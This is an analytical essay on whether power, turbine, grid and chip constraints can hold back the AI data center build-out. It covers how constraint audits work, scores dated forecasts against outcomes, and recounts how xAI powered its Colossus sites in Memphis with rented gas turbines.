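# Physical-constraint objections to the AI build-out and how they fared

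## What a physical-constraint objection claims

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their systems in data centers, which are buildings full of specialised computers that need a great deal of electricity. The newest sites need more than most towns. Forecasts of fast AI progress usually assume that companies will keep building larger sites, and many give dates. Sceptics have often replied that the physical inputs will not arrive in time. They say, for example, that turbine makers have full order books for years ahead, that a utility needs five years to connect a site that a company has promised in two, or that the world's chip plants cannot make enough chips.

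A physical-constraint objection is the claim that a build-out will be impossible, late or much more expensive than its backers have stated. It comes from a constraint audit, which checks whether suppliers could deliver the physical quantities a forecast implies by the date it gives. Some of these objections failed within months and others proved right. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of data center construction and close attention to exactly what the sceptic claimed.

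### What a data center needs

A data center project begins with land, permits and a plan for electricity. Its halls hold rows of racks, steel cabinets a little over two metres tall. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an Nvidia rack that holds 72 AI chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Moving air cannot carry that much heat away, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside release it. Diesel generators provide backup power. For its main supply, a company can connect to the public grid through a substation or generate electricity at or beside the data center, which is called on-site generation. Many do both. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas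 turbines and add a grid connection later.

Much of this work can happen at the same time. While crews put up the building, the developer can have chips, transformers and generators on order and an application in the grid connection queue, where projects wait for a grid operator to study and approve their connections. Each item has a lead time, the time from ordering or applying for it to having it in working use. Some steps must wait for others, as racks go in only after the roof is on. Epoch AI allows 150 days by default between a finished roof and first operation, for the interior, the racks and the network. A project therefore takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, and a sceptic who adds up all the lead times will predict far too late a completion date.

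A gas plant illustrates the difference. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, assume 36 months for the delivery of a turbine and 40 months to build a simple-cycle plant around it. Done in sequence, the two would take 76 months. But the researchers estimate that only 30% of the construction, or 12 months of work, has to wait for the turbine. The other 28 months of work can be done before it arrives, so the total is 48 months.

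For the electrical equipment, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, compiled approximate procurement times and sorted the items by the phase of a project that needs them:

| Item | Lead time (months) | Phase that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-voltage breakers | 4–6 | Opening on on-site power, about month 24 |
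| Batteries with inverters | 9–15 | Opening on on-site power, about month 24 |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 | Opening on on-site power, about month 24 |
| High-voltage breakers | 12–57 | Finished substation, about month 36 |
| Main substation transformers | 36–52 | Finished substation, about month 36 |
| Grid connection | 48–60 | Grid supply, months 48–60 |

In this scheme, the site opens on turbines and batteries alone because it doesn't need any of the slowest items yet. Its time to power (from the start of the project to the first usable electricity) is two years with on-site generation and four to five years without. The scheme is a proposal that the three engineers tested in simulation. Its schedule is tight because it puts the transformer at month 36, the bottom of the range in their own table.

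Butt, Fatima and Li (2026) observe in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* that securing grid capacity can take longer than building the facility. When it does, the grid connection is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace at a given moment. More of any other input would not help, and extra chips would sit unused. Once the developer finds another source of power, something else becomes the binding constraint, perhaps the supply of chips.

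### Units of power and computing

Engineers give the size of a data center in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A site's size can refer to either its IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or its facility power, which also includes cooling and losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site.

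The gap is wider for estimates that start from the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the rest of the server (such as ordinary processors and memory), by 1.14 for other computing equipment (such as network equipment), and by 1.4 for the facility, for a combined factor of 2.44. By these figures, multiplying a chip's rated power by the number of chips gives less than half of the power the site needs.

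Because chips also differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI bases the conversion on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100. Rankings can change with the unit. In Epoch AI's count from late 2026, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, against 946 MW for Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). But Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents against 818,000. Its facility power would be about 1.2 GW at a typical ratio of 1.3 to IT power, so a prediction about "the first gigawatt sites" could be right or wrong about Colossus 2 depending on whether the forecaster meant IT power or facility power.

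### The audit as a calculation

An audit takes one input, such as electricity or chips, and compares two quantities at a date T, measured from today. Q is the quantity that the forecast requires by T. A(T) is the quantity available by then. It consists of D, the existing stock that builders can divert from other uses, plus the new supply S from every source whose lead time L ends by T:

A(T) = D + S₁ + S₂ + … (only sources with L ≤ T)

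The objection succeeds for that input if Q exceeds A(T). A build-out needs all of its inputs, so the sceptic has to find only one shortage. But to establish it, the sceptic must count every source of supply, including those nobody has used for this purpose before.

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) contains an audit of this kind, carried out for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. The consultancy added up forecasts of data-center demand from American grid operators and utilities, used an estimate of an AI chip's electricity use to work out how many chips the forecasts implied, and compared that number with projected world production. The planned American sites would need 90% of the world's additional chips from 2025 through 2030, although the United States accounted for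 less than half of chip demand. The accompanying press release, *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025), adds that the forecasts covered only 77% of the American power market.

Because 90% is less than 100%, there is a shortage only if buyers in other countries keep most of their share. That is a reasonable premise, but it is about markets. The consultants also used their result to challenge the utilities' forecasts. They concluded that developers apply for electricity in several places for the same facility and will not build everything they have applied for. Any audit can end up with an inflated Q if it relies on inflated figures.

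The diversion term D is easy to overlook. A chip plant takes three to five years to build, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major AI companies can sustain their growth in the near term by capturing large fractions of the existing chip stock. According to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, the American grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. Developers can also reduce Q, though sometimes not by much. In the baseline case that Butt and colleagues modelled, $100 million of solar panels and batteries lowered the grid capacity a site needed by about 6%.

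An invented example shows how much the result can depend on one entry. A company announces a site with 200,000 H100 chips, to open in 24 months. Newkirk and colleagues put the design load of a site with 100,000 such chips at roughly 131 MW of facility power, so Q is 262 MW. The company can take over a 50 MW grid connection from a closed factory on the land, so D is 50 MW. The utility quotes 54 months for a larger connection, and the makers of large gas turbines quote 60. Both dates fall after month 24, so both sources count as zero. A(24) is therefore 50 MW, the site is 212 MW short, and the objection succeeds.

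Now suppose that everything else stays the same, but another supplier can install nine small turbines of 30 MW each within 20 months. The turbines add 270 MW, which raises A(24) to 320 MW. That is 58 MW more than needed, so the objection fails. The sceptic's arithmetic was correct, and so were the lead times for the grid and for large turbines, but the audit left out small turbines.

Published lead times make this mistake possible. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a gas turbine at almost five years, and Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, while Ghosh and colleagues give 18 to 24 months for the small models. But substitutes have their own requirements. Nine turbines need a gas supply and an air-quality permit, and the auditor has to repeat the calculation for those. If every developer turns to small turbines at once, the wait for them will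 grow too. How much weight an audit deserves depends largely on how often such substitutes become available, and to how many builders.

### Strength and scope

"There isn't enough power" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the build-out is impossible, because no combination of sources would deliver Q by T at any price. It may mean that the build-out will be late, with Q arriving after T. The delay between a project's announced date and the date it is working is called its slippage. Or it may mean only that the build-out will cost more, because the builder can meet the date by paying for a more expensive source.

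People rarely keep these claims separate. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports in a paper on American energy policy that some people make the claim of impossibility, thinking the country "simply cannot bring online" the infrastructure for AI leadership within several years. A writer at the technology news site 404 Media combines claims about delay and cost, objecting to plans for on-site generation because power plants and transmission lines will take years and cost billions more than the data centers. Spending more can sometimes avoid a delay, which leaves only the objection about cost. In the invented example, the small turbines allow the site to open in month 24, but their electricity may well cost more than the utility's, so a sceptic who had predicted only a higher bill could still be right.

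The scope of a claim matters just as much, because the diversion term differs between one leading site, the typical project, and the national or world total. A rich company can outbid others for turbines or chips and so open its leading site on time, but the typical developer may be among those outbid. Outbidding doesn't increase the world total, because it only changes who gets the equipment.

One event can therefore refute a claim at one scope without refuting claims at others. By Ostrovsky's account, xAI's first Colossus site, the best-known counterexample, started up in 122 days at 140 MW. That refutes any claim that no leading site could have power within a year. It does not show how long an ordinary developer waits, and 140 MW is less than 1% of the 19.6 GW of facility power at the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers. Likewise, a late site in one state is weak evidence about the median project,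 and the national total can reach its target even if many sites are late, provided that others are ahead of schedule or that companies announced more capacity than the target required.

Some comparisons deliberately use quantities of different scope. The Institute for Progress (IFP) compares possible growth of more than 130 GW in the world's AI power demand by 2030 with forecast growth of 30 GW in American generation. This is a sensible way to ask whether the United States could host the whole build-out, but it would be a poor argument for a world shortage, because other countries build power plants too. IFP's comparison and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could both be correct, because the report covers a much narrower quantity, the power needed for the largest single training runs. On current trends, those runs will need 4 to 16 GW in 2030, and the report judges that energy will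 probably not stop them from growing before then.

### When an objection counts as outpaced or held

An objection can be scored only if it makes a dated claim about a specific quantity and the outcome has been observed at the same scope as the claim. It was *outpaced* if the quantity was in working use by that date or, for a claim about cost, if the builder got it without the predicted extra expense. It *held* if the quantity was missing, late or more expensive in the way the sceptic had predicted. "AI will run out of power" can't be scored because it gives no date or quantity.

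The outcome can be hard to observe, partly because companies define "operational" differently. Epoch AI found that some count from the day a site first draws power and others from the day its computers come online. Consumption can also be misleading, because average use is typically 60–80% of capacity. The invented site could draw an average of 180 MW in its first month and still have its full 262 MW available. In that case, the claim that it would not have the full amount would be outpaced.

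The score also doesn't show why a site was delayed. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Methodology* show that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, which suggests a delay. But companies stop building when they lack money, customers or a settled design, as well as when they lack equipment. A sceptic who predicts that a shortage will delay a site can therefore be right about the delay but wrong about the cause. Linking the delay to the shortage requires separate evidence, such as a utility filing or a supplier's delivery record.

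## Dated predictions compared with what happened

Between 2023 and 2025 many people claimed that a shortage of power or equipment would hold back AI, often without giving a date. Lynette Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who thought his company would probably build bigger clusters (groups of AI chips that work together on one job) "if we could get the energy to do it". He was describing the situation at the time, so later events can't prove him right or wrong.

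Only predictions that gave a number of chips or gigawatts for a particular year can be scored. They include a sceptical calculation about power plants and the hardware forecasts behind two well-known scenarios of fast AI progress. Objections are rated *outpaced* or *held*. A growth forecast is rated *met* if the quantity arrived by the date, *missed* if it did not, and *too low* if far more arrived.

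### Computing and power at the end of 2025

Most of the verdicts depend on estimates by Epoch AI, which works out chip sales from manufacturers' financial reports and other evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative worldwide sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were in use, assuming chips enter use one quarter after they are sold.

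Epoch AI estimated how much power all the chips sold would need if they ran at full load at the same time. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to account for everything else on the site. The result was about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The estimate doesn't show that this much power was available for the chips, since some may have been in storage, waiting for a site to open.

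Both totals are for the whole world. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That share of 30 GW is roughly 22 GW, though chips elsewhere may need more power for the same amount of computing. According to Modern Power Systems, a 2025 study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, put American AI capacity at only around 5 GW, with more than 50 GW possible by 2030. Growth within a year is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two estimates probably count different things.

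### A calculation about power plants

In mid-2024 a writer who claimed no expertise in energy posted a calculation online to check whether a lack of power plants could plausibly be holding up data centers, as was rumoured.

The calculation begins with chips. An H100 draws 700 watts at its peak. The writer took servers to account for only about 40% of a data center's consumption and rounded the total up to 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Nvidia had sold about 500,000 H100s in 2023, and the writer expected sales of 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Together these would need 4 to 5 GW, or about 1% of American generation, which averages around 500 GW. Production seemed likely to keep rising, perhaps to 10 million chips a year by 2027. The writer therefore assumed that American data centers would install an average of 5 million a year from 2024 through 2026:

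5 million chips × 3 years × 2 kW = 30 GW

The projected demand is 6% of average generation. AI chips lose value quickly, so their owners run them day and night, and the writer inferred that each one adds to the peak load and so requires new generating capacity. Gas plants were the fastest source of steady power because they take two to three years to build, while a nuclear plant can take decades. To have 30 GW ready by the end of 2026, builders would have had to start on all of it in January 2024. The country had never added more than about 40 GW of capacity in a year, and the plans for 2025 came to only a sixth of the 30 GW.

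The post appeared after January 2024, so its argument, taken strictly, implied that a shortage was unavoidable. But the writer conceded that keeping old plants open and restarting closed ones would help a lot. In the comments, the writer predicted that there would be no actual shortage, because the industry would lobby successfully for faster construction. The remaining claim was that power plants were a bottleneck for data centers.

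The writer's estimate of demand was close when measured in gigawatts, which are safer to compare than chip counts. Two years of installations at the assumed rate come to 20 GW by the end of 2025, against roughly 22 GW from Epoch AI's estimates. Some of the 22 GW belongs to chips from 2022 and 2023, so the additions since January 2024 were probably a little under 20 GW. The writer's 15 million chips and Epoch AI's 15 million H100-equivalents don't show that demand arrived a year early, because the writer counted chips in one country and Epoch AI counts computing capacity worldwide. A newer chip can equal several H100s and use less power than all of them together.

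Data centers' actual electricity use rose more slowly. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives their American consumption in 2023 as 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours), an average of 20 GW. The investment bank Goldman Sachs puts demand in 2025 at 31 GW. By these figures, the average load from data centers of every kind grew by about 11 GW in two years, a little more than half of what the calculation implied. The figures differ because chips rarely draw their full rated power, some of those sold in 2025 were not yet running, and the average for a year is lower than the level in December.

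The demand estimate somewhat overstated electricity use, but the argument failed in the step from electricity demand to power plants, where the writer counted only new plants that take at least two years to build. In the terms of an audit, this sets D, the supply that builders can divert, to zero and ignores every faster source of new supply.

CSIS describes several of the missing sources of power. In 2023 planners expected 70–100 GW of coal capacity to close by 2035, but utilities have since postponed closures, so new plants can serve data centers instead of replacing old ones. xAI rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis site, which cost much more per unit of electricity than power from a large plant. Developers also installed a record 30 GW of solar panels in 2024, though CSIS would count only about 4 GW of that toward supply at peak times. It is hard to say how much each source contributed,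 but none required starting construction of a gas plant in January 2024.

The milder claim, that electricity would be a bottleneck, did better. According to CSIS, the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity in 2025 to run the chips they already owned, and new data centers in Northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years. The strict version held that demand could not grow on this scale unless work on 30 GW of new power plants started immediately. Demand grew faster than that through 2025, though the prediction runs to the end of 2026.

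### Unused capacity outside peak hours

Readers of the post objected that 500 GW was an average. The country had more than 1,000 GW of generating capacity, and over 800 GW even without renewables, because utilities build enough for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings of the year. Much of it sits idle the rest of the time, so a data center that agreed to shut down during rare peaks could use existing plants. Cryptocurrency miners had already done something similar. The federal Energy Information Administration estimated that miners used 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity, and reported that some existing plants ran more to supply them and some miners cut back at peak times. The readers admitted that some of the idle plants were old, inefficient or legally limited in how many hours they could run.

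CSIS, by contrast, concludes that the country as a whole has "effectively no 'spare capacity'". It starts from 1,318 GW of rated capacity and reduces each type of plant to what a grid operator can rely on at peak demand. It uses the percentages that PJM, the largest American grid operator, applies: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Rated capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but most of the growth came from wind and solar while coal plants closed, so the reliable total has stayed flat or may have fallen.

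These positions are compatible, because CSIS is describing the hour of highest demand and the readers were describing the other hours. Which one matters in practice depends on whether AI companies will accept interruptions. One participant in the discussion doubted they would because of the cost. An H100 priced at $40,000 might lose $8,000 of its value in a year, so leaving it idle for 10% of the time would waste $800. But the peaks are much shorter than that. In the estimate Ostrovsky cites, data centers would give up 0.25% of their annual consumption, and 0.25% of $8,000 is $20. The cost of idle chips is a weak reason to refuse, but companies may still refuse because their customers expect constant service or because utilities don't offer interruptible connections.

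### The scenario figures

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its hardware chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimated that the 2022 GPT-4 cluster equaled about 10,000 H100s. He then extended the trend in training compute, which was roughly tripling each year, and projected that the largest cluster would need about 100 MW in 2024, 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, with a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of current American electricity production.

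Aschenbrenner's figures for 2024 and 2026 were about right. xAI opened its first Colossus site at 140 MW in 2024, and Colossus 2 has since slightly exceeded both the gigawatt and the million H100-equivalents that he expected for 2026. His later figures look too high. The largest cluster in his series doubles about every seven months, but according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues from about 1 GW in late 2026, the record will reach 10 GW in mid-2029, half a year later than he predicted, and 100 GW in 2032, two years later. He called his numbers rough, and a half-year error would be small, but a two-year error would matter more to anyone who uses the series to date other events.

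Aschenbrenner thought power was already the binding constraint on clusters of 1 GW and above, and he proposed using natural gas to supply it. He estimated that about 1,200 new wells could fuel a 100 GW cluster and that 40 drilling rigs could complete them in less than a year. He recognised that turbines would be harder to obtain than gas, but still expected that an efficient gas plant could be built in about two years.

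CSIS agrees with Aschenbrenner about the fuel. It reports that gas plants can take as little as a year to build, but that the main turbine makers had orders extending past 2028, so a project that ordered turbines in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. Bye adds that one of the few very large gas plants built in the US in recent decades, a 3.6 GW facility in Florida, took five years from permit to completion. Aschenbrenner's two years was much too short for a developer without an early place in the turbine queue.

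The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the other scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) projected the world's stock of AI chips from the growth of the factories that package them and make their memory. It forecast 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. The 2025 figure is close to Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million sold and about 16 million working. The 2026 figure also looks attainable, since Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. At that rate, 20 million would become about 52 million.

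Dean's power figures were much less accurate. He expected AI data centers to need 15 GW at the end of 2025 and 29 GW at the end of 2026, but Epoch AI's total was already about 30 GW in 2025. The main reason is that Dean allowed too little power for everything around the chips. His totals work out at about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent in 2025, and Epoch AI's at 1.5 kW. A sceptic who used Dean's 15 GW to test the scenario would have understated the real power requirement by half.

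The same discrepancy makes the forecast for 2027 harder to fulfil. Dean gives 62 GW for 100 million H100-equivalents, but if his figures are still too low by the same proportion, those chips will need about 110 GW. With 72% of them in the United States, the American share would be around 80 GW. Goldman Sachs expects all American data centers, including those that do no AI work, to have roughly 95 GW of capacity by the end of 2027. That would leave very little room for ordinary data centers, so meeting the scenario's power needs will be much harder in its last year than in its first.

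The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that growth in compute was mostly on pace. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute. The graders averaged by category so that these would not dominate; a simple mean of all 15 would have given 75%. The group had an interest in the result, but Epoch AI's sales estimates support its finding on the number of chips.

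The largest training run may have been an exception. Dean expected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations to finish by February 2026. The graders' best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but the graders were very unsure because companies reveal so little. If the larger run never took place, a global chip shortage is a poor explanation, because the total stock of chips grew as forecast. Companies may have used their chips for other work or not had enough of them in one place.

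### Total electricity use and forecasts for 2030

Some of the most modest forecasts turned out to be too low. In 2024 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that AI data centers would use 90 TWh in 2026 (an average of about 10 GW). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, disagreed at the time and expected demand for AI data center capacity to pass 10 GW by early 2025. Dean later put the total at 9 GW for the end of 2024, so SemiAnalysis was close. The consultancy Gartner estimates that AI servers used about 95 TWh in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By those estimates, AI's electricity use passed the IEA's 2026 projection a year early and will be nearly double it in 2026.

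Most of the sceptical forecasts are for 2030. In late 2024 IFP compared world AI demand with American electricity generation and concluded that, if both trends continued, companies would have to build most new AI data centers outside the United States. So far they haven't, as the American share of 72% shows, although that share includes chips from before the forecast. IFP recommended generating power on site because permits for new transmission lines and grid connections could take ten years, so its forecast applied only if developers didn't follow that advice.

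In its audit, London Economics International doubted that the United States could take 90% of the world's additional chips, and put the American share of chip demand below half. The objection may yet hold, because the American share of computing capacity is 72%. But if computing capacity is a fair measure of chip demand, the gap is less than half as wide as the firm assumed.

Bye's early 2025 article has the most detailed forecast for individual sites. She expected between a handful and a few dozen possible sites for a 1 GW data center by 2030, and at most three for a 5 GW one, if any. She expected local power supply to be the limit. Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, was due to add about 5 GW for data centers by 2030, and one 5 GW site would use all of it. A new transmission line would take around ten years. A developer could build a gas plant on site, but would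 need permits and a lead time of three to five years. Two sites have since passed 1 GW of facility power, which is consistent with her forecast. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 GW of IT power in late 2028.

She also reports Meta's target of having 1 GW online at its largest site in 2025. According to Epoch AI's trend, the largest site anywhere had about 0.5 GW of IT power at the end of that year. Meta may have reached the target if it was counting all its sites together.

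Bye cites an earlier Epoch AI projection for chips, with a median of 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 and a range of 20 million to 400 million. If the projection refers to cumulative production, the industry reached the bottom of the range five years early. Under Dean's forecast, it would reach the median in 2027.

### The scored predictions

| Who | Date | Claim | Strength and scope | Outcome so far | Verdict |
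|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2024 | AI data centers use 90 TWh in 2026 | Amount of growth; world | About 95 TWh in 2025; 175 TWh expected in 2026 | Too low |
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | Demand for AI capacity passes 10 GW by early 2025 | Amount of growth; world | About 9 GW at the end of 2024 | Met, approximately |
| Power-plant calculation | Mid-2024 | Shortage by the end of 2026 unless work on 30 GW of plants began in January 2024 | Late; United States | Chips needing about 22 GW sold by the end of 2025 | Outpaced through 2025; final date unresolved |
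| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Largest cluster about 1 GW and 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Possible on time; leading site | About 1.2 GW and 1.11 million | Met |
| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Largest cluster 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030 | Possible on time; leading site | Current trend gives mid-2029 and 2032 | Unresolved |
| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Efficient gas plants take about two years | Lead time; United States | Orders placed in 2025 unlikely to produce power before 2030 | Missed for new orders |
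| IFP | Late 2024 | Most new AI capacity goes abroad by 2030 if trends continue | Insufficient supply; United States | 72% of capacity since 2022 in the United States | Unresolved; evidence against so far |
| Meta, reported by Bye | Early 2025 | 1 GW online in 2025 | Possible on time; one site | Largest site anywhere had about 0.5 GW of IT power | Missed, if it meant one site |
| Bye | Early 2025 | At most three 5 GW sites by 2030 | Insufficient supply; United States | None yet | Unresolved |
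| CSIS | 2025 | More than 80 GW of data center capacity in development could open by 2030 | Possible on time; United States | Part of it built | Unresolved |
| Dean | April 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Amount of growth; world | 20 million sold, about 16 million working | Met, approximately |
| Dean | April 2025 | AI data centers need 15 GW at the end of 2025 | Amount of growth; world | About 30 GW | Too low |
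| Dean | April 2025 | Training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026 | Possible on time; one company | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's | Probably missed |
| Dean | April 2025 | 100 million H100-equivalents and 62 GW at the end of 2027 | Amount of growth; world | Chips on course; power probably too low | Unresolved |
| London Economics International | 2025 | Chip supply can't support forecasts of American demand to 2030 | Impossible; United States | American share 72%, against the 90% required | Unresolved |

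The mistaken forecasts of electricity use were too low, and the mistaken forecasts about construction expected it to go faster than it did. Both errors made the build-out look easier than it was, but the number of chips and the size of the largest sites still kept up with the forecasts for 2025 and 2026.

The table is a poor guide to how often sceptics are right. Only one of its objections has a date before 2030, and people who publish their arithmetic may be more careful than those who don't. The verdicts also depend on each other. If Epoch AI has overestimated chip sales, for example, Dean's forecast for 2025 and the power-plant calculation would both need new scores.

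### Later assessments of the power limit

Specialists still disagree about how much the power supply limits AI growth. CSIS called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity in 2025, ahead of access to advanced chips. A Gartner analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware in 2026 also said that power availability limits AI capacity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, energy will probably not stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030. Epoch AI argued in December 2025, mainly on grounds of cost, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

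These sources disagree less than they seem to. CSIS addresses what limits the growth of the whole American industry, and growth can be very fast even when something limits it. Its paper allows for more than 80 GW of data centers by 2030. The safety report's judgement covers only the largest single training runs, so it can be correct even if most developers wait years for a grid connection.

CSIS believes that the power shortage has left large numbers of chips unused. If the problem were widespread and lasting, one would expect buyers to have reduced their orders, because an idle chip loses value every month. Instead, Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This fits better with delays that companies can work around than with a national ceiling on power, though some buyers may be ordering early for sites that will open later.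 Epoch AI's figure of 16 million working H100-equivalents can't settle how many chips are idle, because it relies on an assumed delay between sale and use. That would require a count of the chips installed and running.

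## How xAI powered Colossus before the grid could

When Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, the local grid could supply only part of the electricity, so the company relied on rented gas turbines. It used the same method on a larger scale for Colossus 2 a year later. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI. Many of the numbers in this section come from Musk or from companies that do business with him, and a federal court is now considering whether the turbines are legal.

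### The factory and the 122 days

xAI leased a disused factory in south Memphis where Electrolux had once made household appliances. A 1.1 GW gas power plant stood across the street, and a 16-inch gas main served the site. The city's chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024, which came as a surprise, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. By early September, Musk said, a cluster of 100,000 H100s was online. The chips sat in four halls of 25,000 each. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, quotes his post: "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days."

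The post gives no starting event for the count. Counting back from 2 September gives 3 May, about a month before the public announcement. Hetzner reports that xAI chose the site only in June, at most 93 days before the post, so the count probably starts with a private step, such as a decision or an order for equipment. It leaves out the construction of the factory, which was already standing, and part of the wait for chips, because xAI took some that Tesla, Musk's car company, had already received. In an audit, both the factory and Tesla's chips belong under D, the diversion term.

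Nvidia also gives the figure of 122 days and says training began just 19 days after the first rack arrived. But Nvidia has an interest in the story, because it sold xAI the chips and takes part of the credit for building the cluster. The first training run could have used a few racks or all of them. Epoch AI lists 25,000 H100-equivalents at the site on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. The August figure matches one finished hall, which suggests that xAI opened the halls in stages. The September entry has the same date as Musk's post, so it may not be independent evidence.

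The factory already had a roof, so the fairest comparison is with Epoch AI's default of 150 days from roof to first operation. xAI took four months, about a month less, at an unusually large site. Getting the electricity in that time was far more unusual.

### Power for the first site

In July 2024 the factory had 8 MW of grid power. Its substation could carry up to 50 MW, and xAI had asked the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, for 100 MW beyond that. According to Hetzner, the utility estimated that the finished cluster would draw up to 150 MW.

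Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 H100s needs 131 MW. At that rate, a supply of 8 MW could run about 6,000 of the chips, and the full 50 MW could run about 38,000. xAI made up the difference with portable gas generators, at least one of which was a 16 MW model. Covering the rest of the design load would have taken six to eight generators of that size, depending on how much of the substation's capacity the utility had made available by September. Tesla batteries smoothed sudden changes in the load.

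The generators arrived quickly because xAI rented them. A year later, one rental company, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had about 240 MW of turbines at the site, according to the SemiAnalysis report *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

Musk had promised to double the cluster to 200,000 chips within a few months. Heffernan reports in *SpaceX* that the company says on its website that this took 92 days. Epoch AI dates the larger cluster to 17 February 2025, 168 days after Musk's first post. Either the 92 days began after that post or the company counted chips that were installed but not yet working. On either count, the doubling took less than six months. By September 2025 xAI had added about 30,000 newer GB200 chips, and the site had reached about 300 MW.

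The grid supply came later. In June 2025 The Independent reported that xAI was spending $35 million on a new substation. The turbines had run since 2024 without an air permit, under an exemption that allowed 364 days of operation. By June 2025 xAI had applied to the county health department for a permit covering 15 turbines, while the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) said as many as 35 were on site. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

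### Colossus 2 and the power site in Mississippi

Ontiveros and colleagues date the start of Colossus 2 to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two neighbouring sites. By 22 August, they counted 119 air-cooled chillers there. They estimated that the chillers provided roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips, and concluded that xAI had built in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

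That comparison is about cooling equipment, and SemiAnalysis itself notes that chips start working some time after a data center is ready for them. Epoch AI lists no computing capacity at Colossus 2 on 8 September 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents on 19 October, seven and a half months after the purchase. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, by the trade journalist Skidmore (2026), dates first operation to January 2026, about ten months after the purchase. xAI was very fast by either date, but "six months" refers to an earlier stage than the 122 days claimed for the first site.

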